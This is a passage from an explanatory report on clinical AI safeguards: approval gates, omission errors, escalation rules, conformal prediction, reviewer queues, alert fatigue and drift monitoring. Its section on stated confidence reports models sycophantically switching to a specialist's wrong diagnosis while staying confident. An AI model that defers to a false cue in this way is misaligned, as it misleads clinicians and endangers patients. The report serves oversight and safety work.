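These numbers don't show that g-AMIE is better than clinicians at ordinary work. Physicians usually discuss possible diagnoses while interviewing patients, and nobody had trained the human groups to withhold them. Vedadi and colleagues call the workflow AI-centric and warn against using the results to compare the professions. A single evaluator judged whether each interview contained advice. The study also used actors and text chat, and all its authors worked for the company that makes AMIE.

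The experiment also does not show how much the rule contributed to safety. Every group followed it, so there was no comparison with a version of AMIE that could advise patients directly.

The approval step made a physician responsible for g-AMIE's advice but did not reliably improve the advice. The reviewing physicians accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, but independent physicians judged that the reviewers had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. The reviewers' edits did not improve the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 93.3% of cases, including 21.7% in which they made it worse.

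Review took about 40% less time than a full text consultation, although the consultation times came from an earlier study. Much of the design's appeal is that physicians can review cases when convenient, which suits routine primary care. But a patient with a suspected clot can't wait in a review queue. In the emergency department, the clinician who asks for the enoxaparin dose would also approve it, so the approval step adds no second opinion.

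### Errors of omission

Every check described so far examines something the model proposes. If the model gives a correct first dose but doesn't mention that someone must review the kidney result, a gate that checks only for forbidden content will not catch the omission.

Most severe errors were omissions in NOHARM, a benchmark from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). The team started with 100 cases in which a generalist doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and altered details of each to make 1,000 variants. For each original case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

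The main analysis in the 2026 revision covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a gate that stopped every harmful recommendation would still have left them in place.

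Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser that recommends nothing. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the models. A gate that blocked every recommendation would do just as badly if the clinician then took no action.

One NOHARM case shows how harmful recommendations differ from missing ones. A patient with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and the doctor asked whether treatment could continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs. A rule against repeating a drug after a severe reaction could block that answer. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and urgently referring the patient to an allergy specialist. If GPT-5.5 had left out the referral, the same rule would still have let its answer through.

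The benchmark probably overstates how many omissions would matter in practice. Its strict automatic grader can count an action as missing when the answer implies it but doesn't state it. Many omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The cases were also mostly low-urgency outpatient questions, so the percentages don't apply to an emergency department.

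*IatroBench* (2026) found the same imbalance in all six models it tested. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.09 for harm from what it recommended but 1.13 for harm from what it left out. A model like this would seldom trigger a gate, and a hospital could mistake the lack of logged triggers for evidence of safety. The scores warrant some caution because a Claude Opus model did the grading and an Opus model also had the lowest omission score.

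Clinicians also leave things out, so an order can be incomplete even when the system's recommendation is complete. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 generalist physicians wrote management plans for NOHARM cases. They did better with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but they often left out appropriate actions that it had suggested. Had they included all its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's own answers.

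### Required-element checks

One partial remedy is to list what a complete answer must contain and have software look for each item. ClinGuard includes a completeness check among its gates and sends an incomplete proposal back for revision. For the enoxaparin request, the list might include:

- the dose, unit and interval
- the kidney result, or a statement that it is pending
- an answer to whether the patient is bleeding
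- the time by which someone will review the kidney result
- the plan for the scan

The software should stop an order only when the missing item is needed before the patient receives the drug. For example, it should stop the order if a question about bleeding is unanswered before the first injection, but a missing scan plan can be added afterward. The software should check the list of required items before it shows the recommendation and again before it files the order, because the clinician may remove an item that the model included.

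A model can satisfy a checklist with vague wording. "Monitor kidney function as appropriate" mentions the kidneys but doesn't commit anyone to doing anything. The check is stronger if each item has to match something in the record. If the draft lists the kidney test as pending, the software can look for an open laboratory request. If there is none, nobody has ordered the test.

Some omissions happen when the model produces no output, so there is no draft to check. A timer like the one for the second enoxaparin dose can catch a few of these, because it runs even if no one asks the system another question.

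Writing the lists takes a lot of expert time. In NOHARM, 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for 100 cases, or about 42 per case. A hospital could write short lists for common, high-risk requests, but not for every question a clinician might ask. Longer lists also take longer to read, and a hurried clinician may skip an important item.

Asking the model to be thorough is easier, but the results are mixed. In NOHARM, prompts that encouraged complete answers improved the general models but made the clinical search tools worse. A second model can also look for gaps. Wu and colleagues found that review by a different model improved scores by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review, although the gain depended on a strong model making the final revision. An extra reviewer can suggest a missing step that no list includes, but it takes time and can miss the same step.

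A required-element list also depends on a correct diagnosis. Suppose the patient's chest pain comes from a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, rather than a clot in the lungs. An enoxaparin order could contain every item on the embolism list, pass the gate and cause a fatal bleed.

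## When to hand a case to a person

The enoxaparin gate does not check whether the diagnosis is correct. A second clinician might question it if the system sent them the case in time. But no hospital has the staff to review every recommendation, and each review delays treatment. The system therefore needs a way to choose which cases to escalate.

### Triggers for escalation

| Trigger | Enoxaparin example | What it misses |
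|---|---|---|
| A failed rule | The record has no kidney result and no recorded urgency | Errors that no rule covers |
| Unfamiliar input | The patient is heavier than anyone in the validation data | Wrong data that looks ordinary |
| Disagreement between models | One model suggests a clot, another a torn aorta | Errors that the models share |
| High uncertainty | The model gives two diagnoses similar probabilities | Confident mistakes |
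| High stakes | The drug could cause a fatal bleed if the diagnosis is wrong | Harm from advice that looks routine |

A failed rule doesn't always need a person's attention, even though it is the easiest trigger to program. In the ClinGuard design, the checking layer can approve a proposal, send it back to the model for revision, veto it or escalate it. A dose without a unit can go back to the model, so a pharmacist doesn't have to handle a clerical task. For facts that software extracts from written notes, Wu and colleagues suggest a starting confidence cutoff of 0.9, which a hospital would raise for irreversible actions and lower for administrative drafts.

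A guardrail can also check for disagreement between several runs of one model. This takes little compute, but it misses any case in which the model gives the same harmful answer every time.

In an emergency department, a guardrail can't use high stakes as its only trigger, because it would escalate every treatment dose of a blood thinner. The stakes have to be weighed against the chance that the recommendation is wrong, which is hard to estimate.

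### Stated confidence under pressure

The simplest way to estimate it is to ask the model how sure it is. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) tested this with five models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Gemini 3. Each model diagnosed 200 dental and jaw cases, half of them with images, and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers presented every case three ways: with no hint, with a remark suggesting a particular wrong diagnosis, and with a claim that a specialist radiologist supported that diagnosis.

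The specialist's supposed opinion reduced accuracy from 58.8% to 35.5%. Average confidence fell less, from 89.6% to 76.7%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy widened from 30.8 to 41.2 percentage points.

Confidence is a useful trigger for escalation only if the model is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Without a hint, the models were only about 3.5 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. With the specialist's opinion, there was no significant difference (p = 0.678). A rule that escalated every answer below 80% confidence would probably have sent more cases to a reviewer under pressure, because average confidence was lower, but it would have been little better than chance at picking out the wrong answers.

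Disagreement between models can fail as a trigger, because models that follow the same false cue will agree with one another. In the same study, all five models became less accurate when they saw the specialist's opinion, and Gemini gave the suggested wrong diagnosis in 54% of cases.

A guardrail could run each case twice, once with the clinician's opinion removed, and escalate the case if the answer changes. When ChatGPT had the right diagnosis without a hint, it switched to the specialist's wrong one about 52% of the time. Comparing the two answers would have exposed those switches, but the researchers did not test this as a safeguard, and it needs a second call to the model. A real specialist may also know something that isn't in the record, so a changed answer is a reason to review the case but doesn't prove an error.

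Every opinion in the experiment was wrong, but in a real clinic, following a specialist's opinion would often improve the answer. The team also wrote the cases in Turkish, asked each question once and left the models' extended reasoning features off. The percentages may differ in an emergency department, but they give a hospital no reason to trust a model's confidence without checking it against local results.

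### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The system can hand the case to a person when the set contains more than one answer. The version below requires a fixed list of answers, such as the main causes of chest pain, and a model that assigns a probability to each.

1. **Collect calibration cases.** The hospital takes *n* past cases that the developers did not use to train the model, and for which clinicians have established the right answer.
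2. **Score each case.** The score is one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means the model thought the right answer was unlikely.
3. **Find the quantile.** The hospital chooses *α*, the share of cases in which it will accept a set without the right answer. It sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. This score is the cutoff, *q*.
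4. **Build the set for a new patient.** The set contains every answer for which one minus the model's probability is no more than *q*.

Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration cases and chooses *α* = 0.1. The cutoff is then the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.75, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 25%. If a patient has an 80% probability of embolism and 12% of pneumonia, the set contains only embolism. If the probabilities are 45% and 35%, the set contains both diagnoses and the system escalates the case. It should also escalate when the set is empty because no diagnosis reaches 25%.

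The method comes with a coverage guarantee:

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − *α*.

The guarantee requires the new patient and the calibration patients to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new patient's score is then equally likely to fall in any position among the 100 scores. It has at least a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 positions, in which case the set contains the right answer.

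This argument holds even if the model is inaccurate, and the scores could even be the model's own stated confidence. But if the scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones, most sets will contain several answers and the system will hand almost every case to a person.

The guarantee is an average over patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have healthy kidneys, and their sets contain the right answer 94% of the time. The other 100 have kidney disease, and their sets contain it only 54% of the time. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, although the sets miss the right answer for almost half the patients with kidney disease. The hospital could calibrate each group separately, but it would need enough past cases in each. To guarantee 99% coverage for a group, it needs at least 99 calibration cases from that group, because with fewer the set has to include every possible answer.

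The coverage guarantee applies to all cases together, but the system gives unreviewed advice only when the prediction set contains a single answer. Suppose the system escalates 400 of 1,000 patients and advises on the other 600 without review. With 90% coverage, about 100 of the 1,000 prediction sets lack the right answer. If 90 of those belong to the 600 patients, 15% of the unreviewed recommendations are wrong. A hospital therefore has to measure the error rate among single-answer cases directly.

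Conformal prediction also treats all the diagnoses it leaves out alike. The set in the example leaves out a torn aorta if the model gives it a 10% probability, but a 10% chance is a strong reason to look again before giving a blood thinner. Dangerous alternatives need a separate, lower cutoff.

Finally, the guarantee fails when new cases differ from the calibration cases. This can happen when a hospital buys a tool that the vendor calibrated elsewhere, or when the patients or the wording of requests change over time. If the calibration requests were neutral and a clinician now writes that the consultant has already made the diagnosis, the new case is not exchangeable with the calibration cases, even if the patient is typical. In the dental study, one added sentence reduced accuracy by 23 points.

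### The escalation threshold

Once the hospital has estimated the chance of error, it has to decide how high that chance must be to justify a review. Let *p* be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, *H* the harm if a wrong recommendation reaches the patient, *r* the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and *C* the burden of a review, including the delay.

Without a review, the expected harm is *pH*. With one, the reviewer still misses a share 1 − *r* of the errors, so the expected harm plus the cost of review is *p*(1 − *r*)*H* + *C*. Escalation is the better choice when

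*pH* > *p*(1 − *r*)*H* + *C*, which simplifies to *prH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/(*rH*).

With *H* = 100, *r* = 0.7 and *C* = 2, the threshold is 2/70, or about 2.9%. The system would escalate a recommendation with a 4% chance of error and let one with a 2% chance through.

*H* and *C* have to be in the same units, so someone has to decide how much waiting and staff time is worth accepting to avoid a serious bleed. This tradeoff differs between cases. If delay is dangerous and *C* rises to 10, the threshold rises to about 14%. If *C* stays at 2 but an error would be five times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 0.6%.

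If automation bias or haste reduces the catch rate *r* from 70% to 35%, the threshold doubles to 5.7%, and the system sends fewer cases for review. This drop happens because review has become less useful, but it is easy to misread as a sign that the cases are safer. A hospital in this position should improve the review or stop the system from giving the riskier kinds of advice.

The formula also assumes that reviewers never make a good recommendation worse, but some reviewers' edits in Google's AMIE study harmed the diagnosis. If reviewers replace just 1% of correct recommendations with wrong ones that cause the same harm *H*, the condition for escalation becomes *prH* > *C* + 0.01(1 − *p*)*H*, and the threshold in the first example rises from 2.9% to 4.2%.

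*p* is the hardest number to obtain. A hospital can estimate it by counting errors in similar past cases, but it needs a large number of cases. If clinicians find 3 errors in 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the hospital can't tell whether the true error rate is above or below a 2.9% threshold. With so little data, sending every case of that kind to a reviewer for a trial period is safer than relying on the 3% estimate, provided reviewers can keep up.

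### Reviewer queues

A threshold that works for one case can fail when many cases arrive together. Suppose one pharmacist reviews escalated cases and can complete 12 an hour, or one every five minutes on average. The simplest model of this arrangement is the M/M/1 queue, in which cases arrive at random, review times vary randomly around their average, and one person handles the cases in order. If *λ* cases arrive per hour and the reviewer can complete *μ*, the mean time from arrival to decision is

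*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*).

| Arrivals per hour | Mean time to a decision | Average number of open cases | Cases that take over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 5 | 37% |
| 11 | 60 minutes | 11 | 61% |

The pharmacist can complete 12 cases an hour in every row. Delays grow because cases come in clusters, and a busy reviewer has little spare time to clear the backlog. Going from 10 to 11 arrivals an hour more than doubles the number of open cases, so an unnecessary escalation at a busy hour adds much more to other patients' total waiting time than the five minutes it takes to review.

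Real queues differ from this model. A pharmacist can take urgent cases first, which helps those patients and makes everyone else wait longer. Reviewers may also work faster when the queue is long and so catch fewer errors, which would lower *r* when the department is busiest.

Raising the threshold as the queue grows may seem sensible, since a longer wait makes each review more burdensome. Suppose *C* is 1 for the pharmacist's time plus 0.1 for every minute until the decision. At 6 arrivals an hour, *C* is 2 and the threshold is 2.9%, as before. The threshold rises to 5.7% at 10 arrivals an hour and to 10% at 11.

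Under this rule, a recommendation with an 8% chance of error goes to a pharmacist on a quiet afternoon but straight to the clinician on a crowded night, when the clinician is also less likely to have time to check it. The higher threshold may still be best for a particular patient if the alternative is an hour's wait. But the hospital decides how many reviewers to employ, and a threshold that adjusts itself can hide a staff shortage because the queue never looks long.

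### Smaller scope or more reviewers

A hospital can avoid a rising threshold by adding reviewers. If a second pharmacist of equal speed shares the queue, the mean time to a decision at 11 arrivals an hour falls from 60 minutes to about 6. Each pharmacist would review cases less than half the time. The spare time keeps the queue short, although it looks wasteful on a budget. A hospital could reduce the staffing cost by sharing the reviewers among several departments, as long as they know enough about each department's patients.

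The other option is to narrow the system's scope so that fewer cases need review. If the hospital withdrew the tool from enough request types to reduce escalations from 11 to 6 an hour, one pharmacist could again answer in 10 minutes on average. Clinicians would know they had no AI advice for the excluded requests, whereas with a higher threshold they would receive advice that looked the same as on any other night but lacked its usual review.

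The case for narrowing is strongest where the model adds little. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Lancet Digital Health* study of about 2.1 million hospital encounters in Denmark between 2018 and 2023. The researchers compared predictions of death within 24 hours from the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which staff can calculate from vital signs at the bedside, with those from a machine-learning model that also used laboratory values and medical history.

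The complex model correctly identified 0.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS did among patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4, and 78.1 more per 10,000 among those with a NEWS of 7 or more. Yesil concludes that hospitals could use simple scores on low-risk wards and keep the complex model for patients who are already unstable.

This would remove many alerts with little loss per patient, but there are usually many more low-risk patients, so the total loss would be larger than the per-patient figure suggests. The study was also retrospective and did not test whether narrowing alerts this way saves lives or reviewers' time. For a dosing adviser, the hospital would need to do its own comparison of the tool with what clinicians do without it.

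### A complete escalation rule

Even with enough reviewers, the instruction "escalate to a pharmacist" is too vague. The example rule below applies when a patient has had a first 92 mg injection and the kidney result has not arrived.

| Part | Enoxaparin example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The second dose is due in four hours and the record has no kidney result |
| Recipient | The on-call pharmacist, by name from that night's rota |
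| Evidence shown | Weight, time and size of the first dose, last known kidney result with its date, state of the blood sample, any bleeding, and the decision needed |
| Deadline | 30 minutes |
| Backup | The senior emergency doctor on duty, who has another 30 minutes |
| If nobody answers | The nurse in charge calls the treating clinician. Without a decision, the dose stays on hold until 24 hours after the first |

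The trigger comes four hours early because the pharmacist may need the laboratory to run a new sample. If both deadlines pass, three hours remain.

Besanson's standard requires a person to answer while the action is still reversible, so every deadline here has to fall before the nurse gives the dose. The deadline also has to match the staffing. With one reviewer and 11 arrivals an hour, about 61% of cases would miss a 30-minute limit, and the backup would end up reviewing most cases.

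Who receives a case can matter as much as when they receive it. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores inpatients' risk of getting much worse from 0 to 100. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, a score of 60 or more sends a text message to the hospital's rapid response team, which goes to the bedside when a patient deteriorates. RWJBarnabas chose this team instead of the bedside nurse or attending doctor to reduce administrative work and avoid delays. The message includes the main reason for the alert.

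A specialist team is easier to reach, but it knows less about the patient. For the enoxaparin rule, a pharmacist can judge the dose but may not know that the patient has just started to bleed, so the message has to report any bleeding. It should also show the facts separately from the model's recommendation. If pharmacists see only "92 mg, due 02:00", they review the dose with the same incomplete information that caused the escalation.

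The last row of the table is a clinical choice. Holding the second dose until 24 hours after the first puts a patient with severe kidney impairment on the labelled schedule, but a patient with healthy kidneys would get half the usual treatment for a day while a clot may be growing. A hospital could instead release the dose on time if the patient's last known kidney result was normal and recent. Either choice is better than letting the software vendor decide what happens when no one responds.

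In ClinGuard, hospitals can adjust the cutoffs, time targets and reviewers within set ranges. They can't remove the owner or the escalation route, because the software rejects any pathway without them. This prevents someone from deleting the backup to reduce calls, but it doesn't ensure that the backup will answer.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after seeing many that didn't matter. It may be one reason clinicians override so many drug safety alerts, although some of those overrides are correct.

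Escalating more cases can reduce the number of errors caught, because fatigue lowers *r*, the share of errors the reviewer catches. Suppose the system escalates 100 recommendations, 5 of which are wrong, and the reviewer catches 70% of the errors, or 3.5 on average. The hospital then lowers the escalation threshold, which adds 200 safer recommendations, 2 of which are wrong. If the extra work reduces the catch rate to 40%, the reviewer catches an average of 2.8 of the 7 errors, fewer than before despite doing three times as many reviews.

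The 40% is an assumption, and a hospital can't work out its real figure from its override rate. It could estimate the figure by adding a few test cases with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, with safeguards to keep the test cases away from real patients.

A system can reduce repeated alerts by silencing them for a while. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) describes a deterioration alert that recalculates each patient's risk every 20 minutes and pages staff when it passes a threshold. The software then silences all notifications for that patient for six hours, which also allows time for new data to come in. But if a patient improved after the first page and then deteriorated two hours later, the software would not page staff again. A safer version would end the silence early if the risk rose sharply.

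Another way is to limit the total number of escalations. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues, 2026) includes alert budgets among the safeguards for clinical AI, though the framework is theoretical. A budget might allow a reviewer ten escalations a shift, chosen by expected benefit. But a strict limit has the same flaw as a rising threshold, because the eleventh case on a bad night may be riskier than the first on a quiet one. The budget works better as a warning that the hospital needs to change the scope, the rules or the staffing.

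Hospitals can also change the threshold when clinicians override too many alerts. ClinGuard does this in silent mode and requires clinicians to review individual cases before the new threshold goes live. That review is important because clinicians may be overriding poor alerts or dismissing good ones out of fatigue, and raising the threshold is sensible only in the first case.

### Direct alerts to rapid response teams

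The best recent evidence on escalation at scale comes from RWJBarnabas Health, where 11 hospitals connected the Epic Deterioration Index directly to their rapid response teams. Thomas Nahass and colleagues studied 23,132 high-risk patients, comparing those treated before and after the change (*NEJM AI*, 2026).

RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The risk-adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 18% lower (odds ratio 0.82). The share of high-risk stays with a rapid response activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

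A fall of this size would be very important if the alerts caused it, but a before-and-after study can't establish that, because treatments, staffing and the mix of patients can all change between the two periods. The unadjusted figures give an odds ratio of about 0.76, so adjustment made the apparent benefit smaller. This suggests the later patients were at somewhat lower risk to begin with. The adjustment could only account for differences the hospitals had recorded.

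The definition of a high-risk patient could also have affected the result. The index uses nursing assessments as well as vital signs and laboratory results. If training led nurses to record more signs of trouble, patients with milder illness could have entered the high-risk group and lowered its death rate without anyone receiving better care. The death rate also includes only deaths in hospital, and a visit from the response team may lead to a conversation about hospice care, after which a patient who dies elsewhere is not counted.

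The extra response calls are unlikely to explain the whole fall in deaths. Calls rose by 12.2 percentage points and deaths fell by 4.5, so more than one in three of the extra calls would have had to save a life. Using the adjusted odds ratio lowers this to about one in four, which is still very high. Some of the benefit could have come from earlier visits to patients who would have had a call anyway, or from changes in care unrelated to the response team.

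The hospitals also introduced several changes together. RWJBarnabas Health credits a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications, so the study can't show the effect of the notifications alone. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, uses "associated" for the link with fewer deaths, which fits the design better than the health system's statement that the tool contributed to the decrease.

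NEJM Journal Watch summarises a randomised trial of a different warning system, an algorithm that analysed nurses' documentation in real time. The trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. The death rate was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Random assignment of units makes other changes in care a much less likely explanation for the difference. But systems based on vital signs and similar measurements have had mixed results, so the trial doesn't confirm that the Epic index saves lives.

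*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* studied the Epic index itself in four general medicine units at one academic hospital in 2021 and 2022. It used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it and is stronger than a before-and-after comparison. Patients who score 59 and 61, for example, should be much alike except that only one sets off the alert, so a sudden difference in their outcomes probably comes from the alert and the care that follows it.

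The alerts in that hospital started a joint review by nurses and physicians on the ward. In a cohort of 9,938 patients, the *Effectiveness* study found that the intervention was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of a rapid response activation, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest. The estimate applies mainly to patients near the alert threshold and doesn't measure the alert's effect on the sickest patients.

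Of the two Epic studies, the one in New Jersey treated more rapid response calls as part of the intended response, while the other counted each call as a bad outcome that better ward care might have prevented. Both views can be right, because one alert went to the response team and the other to staff already on the ward. A hospital therefore has to judge an escalation rule by deaths, cardiac arrests and how long patients waited for a decision, not by whether calls go up or down.

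## Monitoring the system across patients

The gates, timers and escalation rules described so far apply to one patient at a time. A system can pass all of these checks and still get worse, because some failures show up only when someone compares hundreds of cases.

### What checks on single cases miss

Drift can leave every value looking normal. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* distinguishes dataset drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes. New laboratory instruments can cause dataset drift, and a new treatment guideline can cause concept drift. Suppose a new analyser reads every creatinine level 10% too high. Each result passes a range check, but a patient whose true creatinine clearance is 32 mL per minute now appears to have 29, and the enoxaparin gate halves the daily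 dose.

Good overall accuracy can also hide unequal error rates between groups. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) cites a widely used algorithm that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill White patients because it used the cost of past care as a stand-in for need. Its overall performance figures did not reveal this disparity.

Comparing how often a model misses a disease in different groups requires enough patients with the disease in the smaller group. If a hospital sees 200 patients from one group in a year and 3% have sepsis, it has only six cases, too few to distinguish a model that misses a third of cases from one that misses half. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit can find no disparity because none exists, because the group was too small, or because the audit examined the wrong features, and the printed result looks the same in all three cases.

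Overrides can rise slowly without anyone noticing, since each one may have a sensible reason. A guardrail that has stopped working is even harder to spot. Suppose a software update stamps every old kidney result with today's date. The enoxaparin gate would then treat those results as current and stop holding second doses for any patient who has ever had the test. No error message would appear, and a manager who counts held orders could mistake the drop for safer prescribing.

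### What the log has to record

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard record for every run of a medical model. It has nine fields: header, model, user, target, inputs, internal artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. None is specifically for guardrail events, so a hospital would have to add one. A useful log for the enoxaparin adviser might look like this.

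| Record | Enoxaparin example | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with their age and data version | Weight 92 kg from this visit, no kidney result | Missing or outdated data |
| Model and rule versions | Model 2.3, enoxaparin rule 7 | A fault that began with an update |
| Output | Draft order for 92 mg every 12 hours | A gradual change in the advice |
| Guardrail event | Warning shown, second dose held | A rule that has stopped firing |
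| Clinician action | Accepted without opening the laboratory results | Hurried acceptance |
| Times | Request, output, decision and injection | Delays |
| Outcome | Scan result, later kidney result, any bleeding | Wrong advice |

The log should also record each time a rule ran and found nothing wrong. Otherwise, a week without guardrail events could mean either that every order was safe or that the rule never ran.

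MedLog opens a record when the model starts and adds the output, outcome and feedback as they become available. A record therefore exists even if the model crashes, and staff can attach an outcome weeks later.

In a pilot at the University Hospital of Bern, Noori and colleagues logged an intensive care model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure, collecting 223,840 records for 212 patients in 114 days. Clinicians had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and 16.5% of all logged alarms came in the first hour. The alarm rate in that hour was about the same for patients who later deteriorated as for those who stayed stable, so the unit stopped sending those alarms to physicians.

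The log also showed that the more time had passed since a patient's last laboratory test, the lower the model's predicted risk, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Nobody had noticed this failure at the bedside, because clinicians complain about alarms that interrupt them, but nothing prompts a complaint when an alarm fails to sound.

Storing every record in full may be impractical at about 1,000 records per patient. MedLog allows a short record for every run and a detailed one for a sample of runs. A hospital should still keep the full record of every guardrail event, because a random sample could easily miss rare ones.

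### Outcomes that arrive late

The most direct way to monitor a system is to compare its advice with what happened to the patient, but outcomes take time. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), a study of four clinical AI systems, reports typical delays of 1 to 3 days for a transfer to intensive care, 3 to 14 days for a sepsis diagnosis, and 2 to 8 weeks for a confirmed diagnosis in outpatient clinics.

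If a tool advises on 50 patients a day and outcomes take six weeks to collect, it will have advised on 2,100 patients before the first day's results are complete. When the advice is about enoxaparin, a scan may settle the diagnosis within a day, but a patient who bleeds at home two weeks later may go to another hospital, and the bleed may never appear in the log.

Hospitals can monitor inputs in the meantime. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, note that charts of input data work even when the outcome is difficult to measure. Hospitals can also monitor the model's answers. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulation study of medical imaging, estimated how often the AI should report each finding, given patients' ages, sexes and similar data. It then looked for a doubling or halving of the odds of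 a positive result.

The inputs or answers can change even when the advice is still correct. For example, a pneumonia detector should report more pneumonia during an influenza outbreak. A hospital can use these changes to decide what to investigate while it waits for patient outcomes.

### Four systems after deployment

Kopanitsa's study, published in *PLOS Digital Health* in July 2026, examined how early such signals appear. It followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, covering about 1.8 million predictions. Nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds during that time.

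The study used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure discrimination, a model's ability to rank patients by risk. It also measured calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, so they tend to overestimate high risks and underestimate low ones.

| System | AUC: validation, months 0–5, later | Calibration slope: validation, months 0–5, later |
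|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: 30-day risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first three months, the calibration slope was already 0.08 lower on average than at validation, while the AUC had fallen by only about 0.01. A hospital that tracked only the AUC of systems A and B would have seen little wrong in the first six months, although an alert threshold no longer corresponded to the same risk. System D is a partial exception, because its AUC fell by 0.03 in the same period while its calibration slope was still compatible with 1.

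Kopanitsa then compared calibration with signals that were available immediately. In all four systems, calibration was worse when more inputs were missing. Late data was clearly linked to calibration in three systems, while changes in patients' ages and other demographics had little or no link to it. In the ward and sepsis systems, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished documentation.

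Only two of the systems had data on how often clinicians acknowledged or overrode alerts, and neither showed a clear link with calibration. The study therefore supports using missing and late data as early signals, but not acknowledgement or override rates.

The evidence that these signals precede the decline in calibration is suggestive. Missing data in one period predicted worse calibration in later periods, and this held when Kopanitsa left out any one system. But the paper describes the signals as appearing before or alongside the decline, and two measures that both worsen over time can be correlated without one causing the other. The study also didn't set an alarm threshold for missing data, so it can't show how many false alarms such a monitor would raise.

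Some of the early decline may be the usual drop in performance when a system moves from past data to live use, rather than drift, but this makes the further decline after month six harder to explain. The study excluded systems that staff had retrained or adjusted, so well-maintained systems may decline less. Four systems at one organisation are too few to show how quickly a typical system gets worse.

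### A cumulative-sum chart

Someone who looks at weekly figures may dismiss a small rise as chance. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they become hard to ignore. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* describes the method as well suited to small, gradual changes. The chart's value in week *t* is

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*).

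Here *x*(*t*) is the figure for week *t*, such as the share of recommendations that clinicians override, and *k* is a reference value between the normal rate and the rate that would cause concern. The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a limit, *h*. The zero in the formula keeps *S* from going negative, so a long run of good weeks does not delay a later alarm.

Suppose clinicians normally override 20% of the enoxaparin adviser's recommendations, and the hospital sets *k* = 0.25 and *h* = 0.20. In a normal week, *x* − *k* is −0.05, so *S* stays at zero. If the override rate jumps to 30%, *S* rises by 0.05 each week. It reaches the limit of 0.20 in week four and triggers the alarm in week five, when it exceeds the limit at 0.25.

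If the rate instead climbs by two percentage points a week and levels off at 30%, the alarm comes in week eight. A lasting rise to 24% would trigger it only by chance, because 24% is below *k*. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance how large a change matters.

Real weekly rates also vary by chance. If the true override rate stays at 20% and each decision is independent, this chart gives a false alarm about every 19 weeks with 10 recommendations a week, and about every 72 weeks with 20. With 100 a week, false alarms almost never occur. A small department could double *h* to 0.40. False alarms would then be several times rarer, but the jump to 30% would take nine weeks to detect instead of five.

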